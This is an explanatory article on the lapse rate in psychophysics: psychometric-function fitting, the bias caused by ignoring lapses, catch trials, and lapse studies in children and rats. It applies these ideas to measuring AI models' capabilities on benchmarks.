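# Lapse rates in AI evaluation: random off-task responses and the bias they cause in capability and safety measurements

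## The lapse rate in psychophysics

Psychophysics, a branch of psychology, measures how perception depends on physical stimuli, such as how bright a spot must be before someone sees it. Its experiments run to hundreds of trials, and on a few of them the observer blinks or stops paying attention but still has to answer. Psychophysicists call this a lapse, a response that does not depend on the stimulus. To account for lapses, they include a lapse rate as a parameter when they estimate what an observer can perceive. AI evaluators face a similar problem because language models sometimes fail tasks much easier than ones they usually complete, and the evaluators have to decide whether such a failure is noise or reflects a real property of the model.

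### The psychometric function

In a typical detection experiment, the observer sees two brief displays on each trial, one blank and one containing a faint pattern, and says which display held the pattern. The experimenter picks several contrast levels, runs a block of trials at each and records the proportion of correct answers. An example in Wichmann and Hill (2001) has six levels with 50 trials each. The observer is right about half the time at the faintest levels, as expected from guessing, and almost always right at the strongest.

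The psychometric function is the curve that gives the probability of a correct response at each stimulus strength. Its usual form is

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

Here x is the stimulus strength, and F is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that represents the sensory mechanism under study. The guess rate γ is the lower limit of ψ, the performance that remains when the stimulus gives no information. It is normally 1/m with m alternatives, or 0.5 with two. The lapse rate λ is how far the upper limit of ψ falls below 100%. The factor (1 − γ − λ) is therefore the distance between the two limits, and F(x) is the fraction of that distance by which ψ has risen above γ at strength x.

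Wichmann and Hill set F to the Weibull function, F(x) = 1 − exp[−(x/α)^β], where α sets the position of the curve and β its shape. Their simulations use α = 10 and β = 3. If γ is 0.5 and λ is 0.02, the observer is right on 56% of trials at x = 5, where F is about 0.12, and on 80% at x = 10, where F is 0.63. At x = 20 the mechanism is nearly perfect, with F above 0.999, but the observer is right on only 98% of trials, and a stronger stimulus will not raise the score.

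Two numbers summarise the observer's ability. The threshold is the stimulus strength at which F reaches a chosen level, usually one half, and the slope is the steepness of F at that point. For this curve the threshold is 8.85 and the slope is just under 0.12 per unit of stimulus strength. Both are defined on F rather than ψ, so they do not depend on the lapse rate. If the threshold were instead defined as the stimulus strength that gives 75% correct responses, it would be 8.85 for an observer who never lapsed and 9.03 for one with the same eyesight and a lapse rate of 2%.

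Psychophysicists generally treat γ and λ as nuisance parameters because researchers learn little about the senses from them, as Prins and Kingdom (2018) note in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*. Their estimates have to be about right, but nobody runs the experiment to find them.

### From single lapses to the upper limit

The formula describes averages over many trials. To see where λ comes from, it helps to start with one trial, as Wichmann and Hill do in their simulations. On most trials the observer responds to the stimulus. With a small probability ℓ, the lapse probability, something goes wrong, and the chance of a correct response becomes a constant k whatever the stimulus was. Write γ₀ for the guess rate of an observer who never lapses. The probability of a correct response is then

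p(x) = (1 − ℓ)[γ₀ + (1 − γ₀) F(x)] + ℓk

Setting F to 1 gives the upper limit, 1 − ℓ + ℓk, or 1 − ℓ(1 − k). The lapse rate is the shortfall from 100%:

λ = ℓ(1 − k)

Setting F to 0 gives the lower limit:

γ = γ₀ + ℓ(k − γ₀)

The value of k depends on the cause of the lapse. An observer who blinks and misses the display has to guess, and with two alternatives k is 0.5. If this happens on 4% of trials, λ is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 and the upper limit is 98%. The lower limit stays at 50%, because a blind guess is correct as often as a response to a stimulus that carries no information. Wichmann and Hill also consider an observer who fails to respond in time, which the experimenter counts as an error, so k is 0. If this happens on 4% of trials, the upper limit falls to 96% and the lower limit to 48%. Wichmann and Hill keep γ at 0.5 for every k, which is strictly correct only when k is 0.5, but with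 so few lapses the discrepancy is at most two percentage points, at the bottom of the curve.

The upper limit alone does not determine how often an observer lapses. A ceiling of 98% fits an observer who guesses blindly on 4% of trials as well as one who misses the deadline on 2%. Published work often uses "lapse rate" for both the probability of a lapse, ℓ, and the gap between the upper limit and 1, λ. Prins and Kingdom define λ as the probability of a negative response, such as an incorrect one, that is independent of the stimulus. In one of their examples, the observer says whether the lower of two vertical lines lies to the left or right of the upper one. The curve plots the proportion of "left" responses and runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so lapses move both ends. Prins and Kingdom set γ and λ to 0.02 each, which corresponds to a lapse probability of 4% if lapsed responses split evenly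 between left and right. But they also describe 0.02 as the probability that the observer responds independently of the stimulus on any given trial, which would put the limits at 1% and 99% if the split is even. This discrepancy matters little in a vision laboratory, but it matters more when measuring how often a system goes off task, so ℓ and λ need separate names there.

For the derivation to hold, Wichmann and Hill require that lapses be independent of one another, that their probability stay constant within a block of trials, and that k stay constant too. Prins and Kingdom give examples of observers who would violate such assumptions: one who avoids responding "left" after five "left" responses in a row, or one who grows careless as the session goes on. The definition of a lapse also assumes that lapses are equally likely on every stimulus.

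Lapses are rare in trained observers. Wichmann and Hill report rates between 0% and 5% in their own laboratory and do not let the fitted λ exceed 0.06. They write that an observer whose true lapse rate is higher needs "extra encouragement or, possibly, replacement". In *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function*, May and Solomon (2013) refitted 14 published data sets on people's ability to tell two contrasts apart. The fitted lapse parameter was practically zero in seven data sets and ranged from under 1% to about 8% in the rest. One observer had a value of zero for coarse stripes and more than 6% for fine ones. This difference may not reflect a change in attention, since Wichmann and Hill found the fitted λ to be a poor estimate of the true rate. An experiment contains few lapses, and only those at high stimulus strengths can be detected.

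### Lapses, guesses and sensory noise

An observer can be wrong without lapsing. In the standard account of a two-alternative task, described by May and Solomon, each stimulus produces an internal signal, random noise adds to it, and the observer picks the alternative with the larger total. When the stimuli barely differ, noise often reverses their order, and the observer errs while paying full attention. As the difference grows, reversals become rarer, and the probability of a correct response rises from 50% towards 100%. Sensory noise therefore shapes F, but lapses, unlike noise, can keep the curve below 100% even for a very strong stimulus.

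A guess forced by a weak stimulus also differs from a lapse, although the keypress may look the same. A stronger pattern would have been visible to an observer who missed a faint one, but not to an observer who blinked. The word "guess" is a simplification, because people extract some information even from stimuli they feel unsure about. Treutwein and Strasburger, in *Fitting the psychometric function*, keep the term "guessing rate" as a convenient label but acknowledge that several experiments have disproved the idea that guessing is independent of the stimulus. May and Solomon likewise reject the older theory that every detection error is an unlucky guess by someone who perceived nothing, because several of its predictions proved false.

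The simulation curve shows where each kind of error dominates. In the table, an otherwise lapse-free observer guesses blindly on 4% of trials.

| Stimulus strength | Correct, no lapses | Correct, 4% lapses | Share of errors due to lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.9% | 55.6% | 5% |
| 8.85 (threshold) | 75.0% | 74.0% | 8% |
| 12 | 91.1% | 89.5% | 19% |
| 15 | 98.3% | 96.4% | 55% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 98.0% | 99% |

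Lapses are equally frequent in every row. Near the threshold they are hard to detect among the ordinary errors, but for the strongest stimulus they account for almost all errors. Psychophysicists therefore look for lapses on easy trials. If a trial may not have been easy for that observer, an error on it could be either a lapse or an ordinary error.

### Origins in bioassay

The mathematics was used first in psychology, then in the testing of poisons, and then in psychology again. Finney (1952), in *Probit Analysis*, credits the method to the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 studied how often people correctly judge the heavier of two weights. Fechner converted the proportions of correct judgments into units of the normal distribution, which turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. Biologists later reinvented the method to relate the dose of a drug or insecticide to the proportion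 of animals it kills. In the 1930s Chester Bliss named the converted units probits.

Insecticide tests had a complication of their own, since some insects die without any poison. If a proportion C would die anyway, and the dose kills a proportion P of the rest, the total death rate is

P′ = C + P(1 − C)

Solving for P gives Abbott's formula, named after a 1925 paper by W. S. Abbott, although Finney points out that Tattersfield and Morris had used it the year before. In one of Finney's examples, 46% of the grain beetles given the weakest dose of a plant poison were affected. Judging from untreated beetles, about 17% would have been affected without the poison, so the corrected effect of the poison itself is 35%. Finney says the formula requires the two causes of death to operate independently, which corresponds to the requirement that lapses not depend on the stimulus.

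Abbott's correction is the psychometric function with γ = C and λ = 0, so it adjusts only the lower limit. In bioassay, the upper limit reflects natural immunity, the share of animals that no dose will kill. VSNi's *PROBITANALYSIS procedure*, a routine in the statistics package Genstat, can estimate both limits. Treutwein and Strasburger describe the four-parameter curve used in vision research as an extended version of Abbott's formula. They observe that most researchers estimated only the threshold, or the threshold and slope, and set λ to zero or a small constant. This biases estimates of ability when observers lapse.

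Immunity and lapsing produce the same curve from different causes. Immunity is a trait of particular insects, while a lapse can happen to any observer on any trial. An insect can die only once, so a death count cannot show whether 2% of the insects were immune or every insect had a 2% chance of surviving the strongest dose.

### The translation to AI testing

Finney records that Ferguson used the psychophysicists' method in 1942 to analyse items for mental tests, with items taking the place of stimuli. An item is a single question or task. Tests of AI models also consist of items, and the terms from psychophysics carry over as follows.

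| Psychophysics | AI testing |
|---|---|
| Stimulus strength | Ease of the item |
| Trial | Sample: one independent attempt at an item |
| Observer | The model together with its serving software |
| Threshold | Difficulty at which the underlying curve reaches a chosen level, usually halfway |
| Guess rate γ | Score on items far too hard for the model |
| Lapse rate λ | Shortfall from 100% on the easiest items |

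Serving software delivers the question to the model, limits the time and length of the answer, and returns it. Including this software in the observer follows psychophysical practice. Treutwein and Strasburger attribute misses at high stimulus levels to equipment failures as well as lapses of attention. An evaluator who sees only a missing answer cannot always tell whether the model or the software failed.

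The format of the test determines k, as it does in the laboratory. On multiple-choice items with four options, a lapse that produces a random letter is correct a quarter of the time, so a 4% lapse probability gives a λ of 3%. If the lapse produces no readable answer, k is 0 and λ is 4%. On tasks that require a working program or a written proof, a response unrelated to the task almost never succeeds, so λ and ℓ are nearly equal.

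The main difficulty in applying the lapse rate to AI evaluation is knowing how easy a test item is. In psychophysics, an experimenter sets the contrast of a pattern before anyone looks at it, and can show the same pattern fifty times. The ease of a test item has to be estimated, for instance from how long people need to complete it, and two items with the same estimate can have quite different content. An item that is easy for people may also be hard for a particular model. The model will then fail at the easy end of the curve, and fitting the curve will raise the estimate of λ even though no lapse took place.

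Suppose a model answers easy items correctly in 98% of its attempts. It may fail each item about once in fifty attempts, as an inattentive observer would, or it may fail the same two items in every hundred every time, as an immune insect survives every dose. Both patterns give a λ of 2%, but only failures that occur regardless of the item are lapses, which an evaluator could set aside when estimating what the model can do. Whether deployed language models' failures are lapses is an empirical question.

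## How ignoring lapses distorts estimates of ability

If an analyst fits a psychometric function without a lapse rate, the curve has to approach 100% for strong stimuli. Any lapse on an easy trial then counts as evidence about the observer's senses, and even one can shift the estimated threshold and slope.

### One missed trial

Wichmann and Hill show the effect with an imaginary observer who does six blocks of 50 trials. With one trial left, the observer has been right on all 49 trials at the strongest stimulus, which has a strength of 3.5. On the last trial the observer blinks and guesses wrong, so the score for that block drops from 100% to 98%. The table compares the curve fitted before the blink with two curves fitted after it. The thresholds follow from α and β.

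| Fit | α | β | λ | Threshold | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blink | 1.573 | 4.360 | 0 | 1.45 | 1.045 |
| After, with λ fixed at 0 | 1.604 | 2.191 | 0 | 1.36 | 0.560 |
| After, with λ free to vary | 1.543 | 4.347 | 0.014 | 1.42 | 1.062 |

With λ fixed at 0, one error in 300 trials nearly halves the slope. With λ free, the slope hardly changes.

The α of 1.604 in the second row is a correction. The journal article and the manuscript version, *The psychometric function I*, both print 2.604, which does not agree with the slope they give. For a Weibull function, the slope at the threshold is

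F′ = (β / 2α) (ln 2)^(1 − 1/β)

With β = 2.191, the printed α of 2.604 gives a slope of 0.345, while an α of 1.604 gives 0.560. The printed α would also predict 93% correct at the strongest stimulus, where the observer scored 98%. Its first digit is almost certainly a misprint, and the reported slopes are still correct.

The threshold moves little in this example, but the flatter curve changes estimates at high success rates much more. Before the blink, the curve reached 99% correct at a stimulus strength of 2.15. Afterwards, with λ fixed at 0, it reaches 99% at 2.99, as if the observer needed a stimulus 39% stronger. Similarly, failures on very short tasks can distort an AI model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate.

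### Why one failure counts for so much

Analysts usually fit the curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed responses most probable. The probability of many independent responses is a product, so the software maximises its logarithm, which is a sum over trials. Leaving out a constant, it is

log L = Σ log ψ(x) over correct trials + Σ log[1 − ψ(x)] over wrong trials

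A correct response on an easy trial adds almost nothing to the log-likelihood, because log ψ is close to 0 when ψ is close to 1. A wrong response on the same trial adds log(1 − ψ), which falls without limit as ψ approaches 1. The next table shows how much a wrong response adds on increasingly easy two-alternative trials, with lapse rates λ of 0 and 0.02.

| Predicted success without lapses | Contribution of one error, λ = 0 | Contribution of one error, λ = 0.02 |
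|---|---|---|
| 90% | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| 99% | −4.6 | −3.5 |
| 99.9% | −6.9 | −3.9 |
| 99.9999% | −13.8 | −3.9 |

Including a lapse rate in the model limits the penalty for an error. If the curve never rises above 98%, an error always has a probability of at least 2%, and the natural logarithm of that probability cannot fall below about −3.9.

In the blink example, the original curve gives an error at the strongest stimulus a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the one error would lower the log-likelihood by 33 units. With λ fixed at 0, the upper limit cannot move, and only a change in the curve's shape can make the error more probable. The flattened curve raises the probability to 0.2%, which reduces the error's penalty to 6 units. It fits the other blocks less well, but that lowers the log-likelihood by less than the 27 units gained. With λ at 0.014, the penalty for the error is only about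 4 units, and the curve can stay steep.

*Fitting psychometric functions*, a supplement to a study of depth perception, reports a case in which a subject pressed the wrong button on one of ten trials at a depth about 25 times the threshold. In a model without lapses, the probability of that error was too small for the software to represent, so it computed the logarithm as minus infinity. The fit could accommodate the error only by setting the threshold far too high. Allowing a 1% chance of a random response raised the logarithm to −5.3, and the trials near the threshold determined the fit again.

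The same problem occurs at the lower end of the curve in experiments where it starts near zero. If the model's predicted probability of a "yes" to a very faint stimulus is almost zero, one accidental "yes" incurs a very large penalty. This cannot happen in a two-alternative task, because guessing keeps the probability of success at 50% or above.

### Why more trials do not help

The blink example is extreme because the lapse falls on a stimulus much stronger than the rest. To study more ordinary experiments, Wichmann and Hill simulated an observer with the Weibull curve described earlier, whose threshold is 8.85. They used seven placements of the six stimulus levels, lapse rates from 0 to 5%, and totals of 120, 240, 480 or 960 trials. They fitted the curve either with λ fixed at 0 or with λ free to vary between 0 and 0.06. With 2,000 data sets for each combination, they ran 672,000 simulations.

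With λ fixed at 0, the estimates became less accurate as the lapse rate rose. Slopes were up to 30% too low, and thresholds were off by up to about 8% of the stimulus range. Errors were largest for the four placements that included a stimulus with F above 0.9, as expected from the penalty.

Avoiding strong stimuli does not remove the bias. In a two-alternative task, a lapse rate of 5% shrinks the curve's rise above 50% by a tenth at every stimulus strength. If the curve is assumed to end at 100%, its halfway point then appears to be at 9.33, when the true threshold is 8.85. Wichmann and Hill found significant bias in the threshold even for a set of stimuli whose strongest had an F of only 0.7. Strong stimuli also carry much of the information about the slope, so leaving them out makes the estimates less precise.

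Running more trials does not remove the bias either. The number of lapses grows in proportion to the number of trials, and so does the rest of the log-likelihood, so its peak stays at the same wrong values and only gets sharper. The random error of the estimates shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials. Wichmann and Hill treat a bias as serious when it exceeds a quarter of the estimate's standard deviation. Going from 120 trials to 960 divides the standard deviation by about 2.8, so a bias that was just tolerable at 120 trials is nearly three times the limit at 960.

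In the simulations with 960 trials, the estimates of threshold and slope were both seriously biased for every placement at nearly every lapse rate above zero, and the true value often lay outside the 95% confidence interval. The additional data had narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong values. An AI evaluator who adds items to a benchmark but fits a curve without a lapse rate can expect the same.

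Fixing λ at a small nonzero value helps only if that value is about right. In a further two million simulations, Wichmann and Hill found that the bias was negligible only when the true lapse rate was within one percentage point of the assumed one. One of the two researchers regularly saw fitted lapse rates between 0 and 5% for the same observer, a range too wide for any single assumed value to cover.

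Researchers still use fixed lapse rates. In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) simulated observers with lapse rates from 0.5% to 3.5% but assumed 1.75% when fitting. They acknowledge that this biased one method's results whenever the simulated rate was below 0.75% or above 2.75%. They kept the rate fixed because estimating it would have given that method one more parameter than the others.

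### When the data cannot determine the lapse rate

Wichmann and Hill recommend letting the lapse rate, λ, vary between 0 and 0.06 when fitting the curve. In their simulations, this made the threshold and slope estimates essentially unbiased with 480 or more trials, whichever placement of stimulus levels they used.

Later researchers could not reproduce that result. In *The psychometric function*, Prins (2012) confirmed that fixing λ at 0 causes bias, but found that significant bias remained in both threshold and slope when he freed λ as Wichmann and Hill suggest. The bias was greatest with adaptive procedures, which choose each stimulus based on earlier responses. In *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, Prins says that freeing λ after such a procedure may even make the bias worse.

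Linares and López-Moliner (2016) side with Prins, concluding that a free lapse rate sometimes removes the bias but not in general. The documentation for their fitting software, quickpsy, includes a rerun of the seven placements with 960 trials each. This test is much smaller than the original, with ten data sets per combination, and its code does not impose the upper limit of 0.06 on λ. Still, two independent tests have now confirmed the bias, and neither found that freeing the lapse rate reliably removes it.

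An example from Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a guide to fitting software that Prins helped to write, shows why. A simulated observer who never lapses completes 3,000 trials, 600 at each of five stimulus strengths from −1 to 1. The true threshold is 0 and the true steepness is 1. When λ is free to vary, the best-fitting curve has a threshold of −0.29, a steepness of 1.27 and a lapse rate of 6.6%. All three estimates are wrong, but the curve fits the data well because it is almost identical to the true curve at the strengths tested.

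| Stimulus strength | True curve | Best-fitting curve |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 63.4% | 62.5% |
| −0.5 | 68.9% | 68.8% |
| 0 | 75.0% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| 1 | 86.6% | 86.4% |
| 4 (not tested) | 99.1% | 93.2% |

Wherever there are data, the two curves differ by less than one percentage point, which is smaller than the standard error of each observed proportion (1.4 to 2 points). The curves diverge further only at stimuli stronger than any the observer saw. The lapse rate is therefore poorly identified, meaning that very different values of it explain the data equally well. After 3,000 trials, the range of plausible lapse rates was only slightly narrower than the range assumed at the start.

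This explains Prins's condition that an analyst who frees λ needs some trials at stimulus strengths where performance is close to its upper limit. Three of Wichmann and Hill's seven placements had no stimulus with F above 0.9, and adaptive procedures that concentrate trials near the threshold have the same weakness. The Palamedes Toolbox's *Questions and answers* tells users never to collect data with the original psi method, a popular adaptive procedure, and then refit the curve with λ free.

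Wichmann and Hill knew that their estimates of the lapse rate, λ, were poor, but argued that this did no harm because psychophysicists want only the threshold and slope. The argument holds if errors in λ are unrelated to errors in those two estimates. In the Palamedes example, however, a lapse rate that is too high goes together with a threshold that is too low and a curve that is too steep, so the observer looks more sensitive than they are. Fixing λ at 0 usually makes a lapsing observer look less able, so an analyst who instead estimates λ without easy trials may go from underestimating ability to overestimating it. For an AI evaluator, the danger would be mistaking some failures caused by a lack of ability for lapses.

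Published research shows signs of such overestimation. In *Toward a more accurate estimation of perceptual learning magnitude*, Kido, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) examined a standard task in which people practise telling textures apart. Estimated performance matched earlier studies when they analysed their data in the usual way, but was worse when they added easy trials and used Prins's method. This suggests that the earlier studies had overestimated their participants' ability.

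### What catch items add

The remedy is to include catch items, trials so easy that the observer should fail only by lapsing. On these trials F is practically 1, so the success rate is 1 − λ and depends on neither the threshold nor the slope. Once the catch items have narrowed down λ, the other trials can determine the remaining parameters. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of vision in mice, added flashes about 16 times as intense as those used to find the threshold and set the predicted success rate for these brighter flashes to exactly 1 − λ.

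Because lapses are rare, measuring them well takes many catch items. In an experiment with 480 trials split evenly across six stimulus levels, the strongest stimulus gets 80. If the true lapse rate is 2%, there is a 20% chance that the observer makes no errors on those 80 trials, and the standard error of the estimate is 1.6 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take 196 trials, which is a large share of most experiments to devote to a nuisance parameter.

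Prins therefore designed psi-marginal, a procedure that sets the number of easy trials during the experiment. It tracks uncertainty in all the parameters, including λ, but chooses each stimulus only to reduce uncertainty in threshold and slope. It presents a very strong stimulus when a better estimate of λ would reduce that uncertainty fastest. Chopin and colleagues found psi-marginal to be one of the two best of the six methods they compared. But they did not let any of the methods estimate λ, so their comparison does not test how well psi-marginal chooses when to include easy trials.

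An analyst can also estimate lapse rates more precisely without collecting more trials. Palamedes Toolbox recommends estimating one lapse rate for all of an observer's conditions, because a lapse by definition does not depend on the stimulus. It also recommends analysing many observers together, so that each person's estimate draws on everyone else's. But if an observer did lapse more on one kind of stimulus, a shared lapse rate would be too low for that kind and too high for the others.

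### Lapses in children

Lapses matter most in comparisons between groups that differ in attention, such as children and adults. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, cite an earlier study in which 350 schoolchildren got 19% of easy catch trials wrong. They also simulated a staircase, an adaptive procedure that weakens the stimulus after two correct responses in a row and strengthens it after each error, with a true threshold of 10. Even without lapses, the staircase stopped early and overestimated the threshold, at 14.1 on average. The average rose to 15.3 with a lapse probability of 5% and to 16.5 with 10%.

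Two groups with identical hearing could seem to differ if one lapses more often. Witton and colleagues calculate that 15 people per group would be enough for a group that lapses on 10% of trials to appear significantly worse than a group that never lapses. At a 5% lapse rate, it would take 45 per group. When both groups lapsed equally often, lapses did not change the size of the difference between them.

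These simulations probably understate the problem. The highest lapse probability they used, 10%, produces errors on only 5% of catch trials in the simulated two-alternative task, whereas the schoolchildren made errors on 19%. If the children were also choosing between two alternatives, that error rate would imply a lapse probability of 38%. This is nearly four times the highest simulated value, not about twice, as Witton and colleagues describe it.

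In *Psychophysics with children*, Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018) asked how far lapses could explain the difference between children and adults. They tested 70 children aged 6 to 9 and 19 adults, who judged which of two sets of moving dots was faster. Each person did the task under three procedures, with 16 catch trials in each. The youngest children made the most errors on catch trials and the adults made the fewest. Just over half of all participants made no errors on them.

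The youngest children's thresholds were about 0.8 degrees per second higher than the adults'. Manning and colleagues then simulated an observer with a fixed threshold and increasing numbers of lapses. When they fitted a whole psychometric function with λ free, a lapse probability of 25% raised the estimated threshold by 0.18 to 0.26 degrees per second, depending on the procedure. That is roughly a quarter to a third of the age difference, and the rest probably reflects a real difference in perception. A better-chosen fit may show a slightly smaller effect of lapses, because Manning and colleagues capped λ at 0.1, and guessing on a quarter of trials gives a λ of 0.125.

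The estimated threshold depended heavily on the method of estimation. QUEST, one of the three procedures, keeps a running estimate of the threshold that assumes a fixed slope and a lapse rate of 2%. For an observer who never lapsed, this estimate was 0.19 degrees per second higher than the one from a psychometric function fitted to the same trials. At a lapse probability of 40%, it was 2.57 higher, although the true threshold was only 0.97. Fitted functions did better than QUEST's own estimate even with λ fixed at zero, so freeing λ explains only part of their advantage.

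The children's results also show the limits of catch items. With 16 trials, the smallest nonzero estimate of lapse probability is 12.5%, from a single error. An observer who guesses on 5% of trials has a two-thirds chance of getting all 16 right. Manning and colleagues found that catch errors correlated between 0.56 and 0.70 with the lapse rates from the fitted curves, but this is weak support for either measure because the fits included the catch trials.

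A failed catch item may also have a cause other than a lapse. Manning and colleagues mention children who found the whole task extremely hard or forgot how they were supposed to respond. To guard against this, they had required four correct answers in a row at the speed later used for the catch trials, so every child had shown they could do the item. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, a study of how animals judge the rate of flashes and beeps, is stricter. It counts as lapses only the errors that remain where the fitted curve levels off, at its upper or lower limit, because poor sensitivity or too narrow a range of stimuli can also cause errors on the easiest stimuli. It includes lapse rates in the curve only when a statistical comparison favours doing so.

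Witton and colleagues add that an easy trial stands out among difficult ones. It may regain the attention of an observer who was drifting, and catch items would then underestimate the lapse rate on the other trials. Correcting a threshold with catch items requires that observers lapse equally often on easy and hard stimuli, and at every point in the session.

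## Whether lapses in people and animals are random

Corrections based on catch items assume that lapses occur at random. Since 2021, researchers have tested this assumption in several large studies of rats and mice and a few smaller ones of people. It mostly fails, but the lapse rate is still useful for fitting curves.

### Four conditions

The phrase "independent of the stimulus" combines four conditions on the lapse probability, ℓ.

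| ℓ must not vary with | Example of a violation | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The particular stimulus | More lapses on sounds than on flashes | One lapse rate cannot serve all conditions |
| Reward | Fewer lapses when a correct answer pays more | Lapses are part of the decision, not noise added to it |
| Earlier trials | Lapses that come in runs | Confidence intervals are too narrow |
| Stimulus strength | Attention that returns on easy trials | The curve has the wrong shape, which biases threshold and slope |

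Taken literally, the phrase covers only the stimulus and its strength. Lapses must also be independent of reward, because psychophysicists regard a lapse as an accident outside the decision, and of earlier trials, because maximum likelihood treats trials as independent. Each condition can fail while the others hold. For example, an observer who drifts off for ten trials at a time, at moments unrelated to the stimuli, violates only the condition on earlier trials. If every correct answer earns the same reward, researchers cannot tell from the data whether lapses depend on reward.

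### The particular stimulus

For *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati and colleagues (2021) trained rats to judge whether a one-second series of clicks, flashes or both was faster or slower than 12.5 events per second. A rat earned a drop of water by going to the right-hand port after a fast series and to the left-hand port after a slow one. The curve plots the proportion of "fast" choices, so γ and λ add up to the lapse probability. The researchers count every error at the curve's limits as a lapse, even if it turns out to depend on the stimulus.

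Across 17 rats and 347,537 trials, the average lapse probability was 21% for clicks, 17% for flashes and 6% for both together. Curves with a separate lapse rate for each kind of stimulus fit the data better than curves with a shared lapse rate or no lapse rate in 13 of the 17 rats by one standard statistical criterion, and in all 17 by another.

Inattention might still explain the difference, since clicks and flashes together are more conspicuous and may hold a rat's attention better. To check, the researchers mixed in "neutral" trials with both clicks and flashes. The clicks varied as usual, but the flashes always came at 12 per second, so close to the boundary that they gave almost no information. A rat could not tell a neutral trial from an ordinary one without attending to it, so inattention should have caused lapses equally often on both, but the rats lapsed more on the neutral trials.

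This comparison is imperfect because even the strongest neutral stimulus is less clear than its ordinary counterpart. A rat that averages the two rates would perceive 16 clicks and 12 flashes per second as about 14. The curve for neutral trials may not have levelled off within the range tested, which would make its lapse rate partly an extrapolation. The large gap between single and combined stimuli does not depend on this comparison, but the argument that inattention did not cause the gap relies partly on it.

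### Reward

Pisupati and colleagues propose that the rats were exploring. A rat is never quite sure what each port pays, so it sometimes tries the one it believes to be worse. In their model, the probability of going right is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(Q_R − Q_L)])

Q_R and Q_L are the rewards the rat expects at the two ports, and β falls as the rat becomes less certain of those rewards. After an unmistakably fast train, Q_L is zero and Q_R is the full reward r. The probability of going right is then 1/(1 + e^(−βr)), which stays below 1 however clear the stimulus is. If βr is 3, the rat goes the wrong way on 4.7% of such trials. Raising the reward by half cuts this error rate to 1.1%, and reducing the reward to two thirds of r raises the error rate to 11.9%.

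The model also accounts for the differences between stimuli. A rat that is unsure what it heard cannot tell which combination of sound and port earned the water, so it stays less certain of the rewards and explores more.

Changing the reward at one port can test whether lapses come from exploration, inattention or slips of movement. If rats are exploring, a larger reward on the right should reduce lapses on fast trains but not affect those on slow trains. If they are inattentive, they would guess "right" more often whatever the stimulus, so lapses would change on both. Slips of movement would not change on either. The researchers raised the right-hand reward from 24 to 36 microlitres for three rats and cut it to 16 for another three. Lapses on fast trains fell in the first group and rose in the second, while lapses on slow trains did not change. In another test, five rats sometimes received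 water for wrongly going left after a fast train, and again only lapses on fast trains increased.

Some sessions also included trials on which a light marked the port with the water. The rats went to the wrong port on about 1% of these trials or fewer, whatever the reward. These trials required the same movement as the others, so slips in movement can explain only a small part of a lapse probability between 6% and 21%.

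The researchers found a similar pattern when they silenced part of the motor cortex or the striatum on one side of the brain. Lapses increased only on stimuli whose correct port was on the opposite side, and performance on the trials with the light stayed nearly perfect. These results fit a drop in the expected value of one action better than a loss of hearing, sight or movement.

The reward results come from groups of three to five rats, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Human observers usually hear the rules explained and receive a fixed fee, so they have less reason to explore than the rats did. Pisupati and colleagues suggest that exploration may also explain why children lapse more than adults, but they did not test this.

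Economists reach a similar prediction by another route. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, assumes that telling similar stimuli apart takes effort, and that observers decide how much effort a correct answer is worth. Let t be the position of a stimulus on a scale from 0 to 1, with "right" the correct answer above one half, and let p(t) be the probability of answering "right". If all stimuli are equally likely, the observer chooses the curve p that maximises expected payoff minus

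c ∫ p′(t)² / (p(t)[1 − p(t)]) dt

where c sets the price of effort. The integral is large when p changes quickly between neighbouring stimuli, so a sudden jump from 0 to 1 at the boundary would be too expensive. The best compromise is an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends without reaching 0 or 1. A higher payoff makes the curve steeper and brings its ends closer to 0 and 1.

Zhang fitted an ordinary curve with lapse rates at four levels of payoff.

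| Payoff for a correct answer | Lower lapse rate γ | Upper lapse rate λ | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.8% | 20.9% | 7.81 |
| 40 | 9.7% | 9.6% | 9.05 |
| 80 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 11.60 |
| 160 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.84 |

These figures come from a simulation, not from people or animals. Zhang calculated the optimal curve for each payoff, drew 100 simulated choices from it at each of 19 stimulus levels, and fitted the lapse rates to those choices. The table therefore shows what the theory predicts but is not evidence for it. It also shows how misleading a fitted lapse rate can be, since at the lowest payoff the fit implies that the simulated observer lapses on about 42% of trials, even though it has no process that ignores the stimulus.

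Incentives also affect how often people lapse. In *Not all benefits are equal* (Chidharom, Vogel and Rosenberg, 2026), 30 adults watched a stream of letters or digits. They had to press a key for one category, such as odd numbers, and hold back for the other, which appeared on only 10% of trials. The stakes changed every 20 trials. With nothing at stake, participants wrongly pressed the key on 32.7% of the rare trials. That rate fell to 21.4% when each error cost 20 cents, to 17.8% when each success earned 20 cents, and to 14.8% when both applied.

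Participants also responded about 20 milliseconds more slowly when money was at stake, so part of the improvement may come from caution rather than better attention. The task did not vary stimulus strength, so it cannot show whether steepness and lapse rate change together, as Zhang's theory predicts. The results do show that people's errors on easy stimuli can depend strongly on how much a correct answer is worth.

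### Earlier trials

In the classic model, lapses are independent, and the observer has the same chance of not attending on every trial, whatever happened on earlier ones. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, wrote this model as a special case of a hidden Markov model, in which the observer is always in one of several unseen states and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. The classic model has an engaged state and a lapse state, and the chance of a lapse on the next trial is the same from either. The researchers then estimated from the data how many states there were and how long each lasted.

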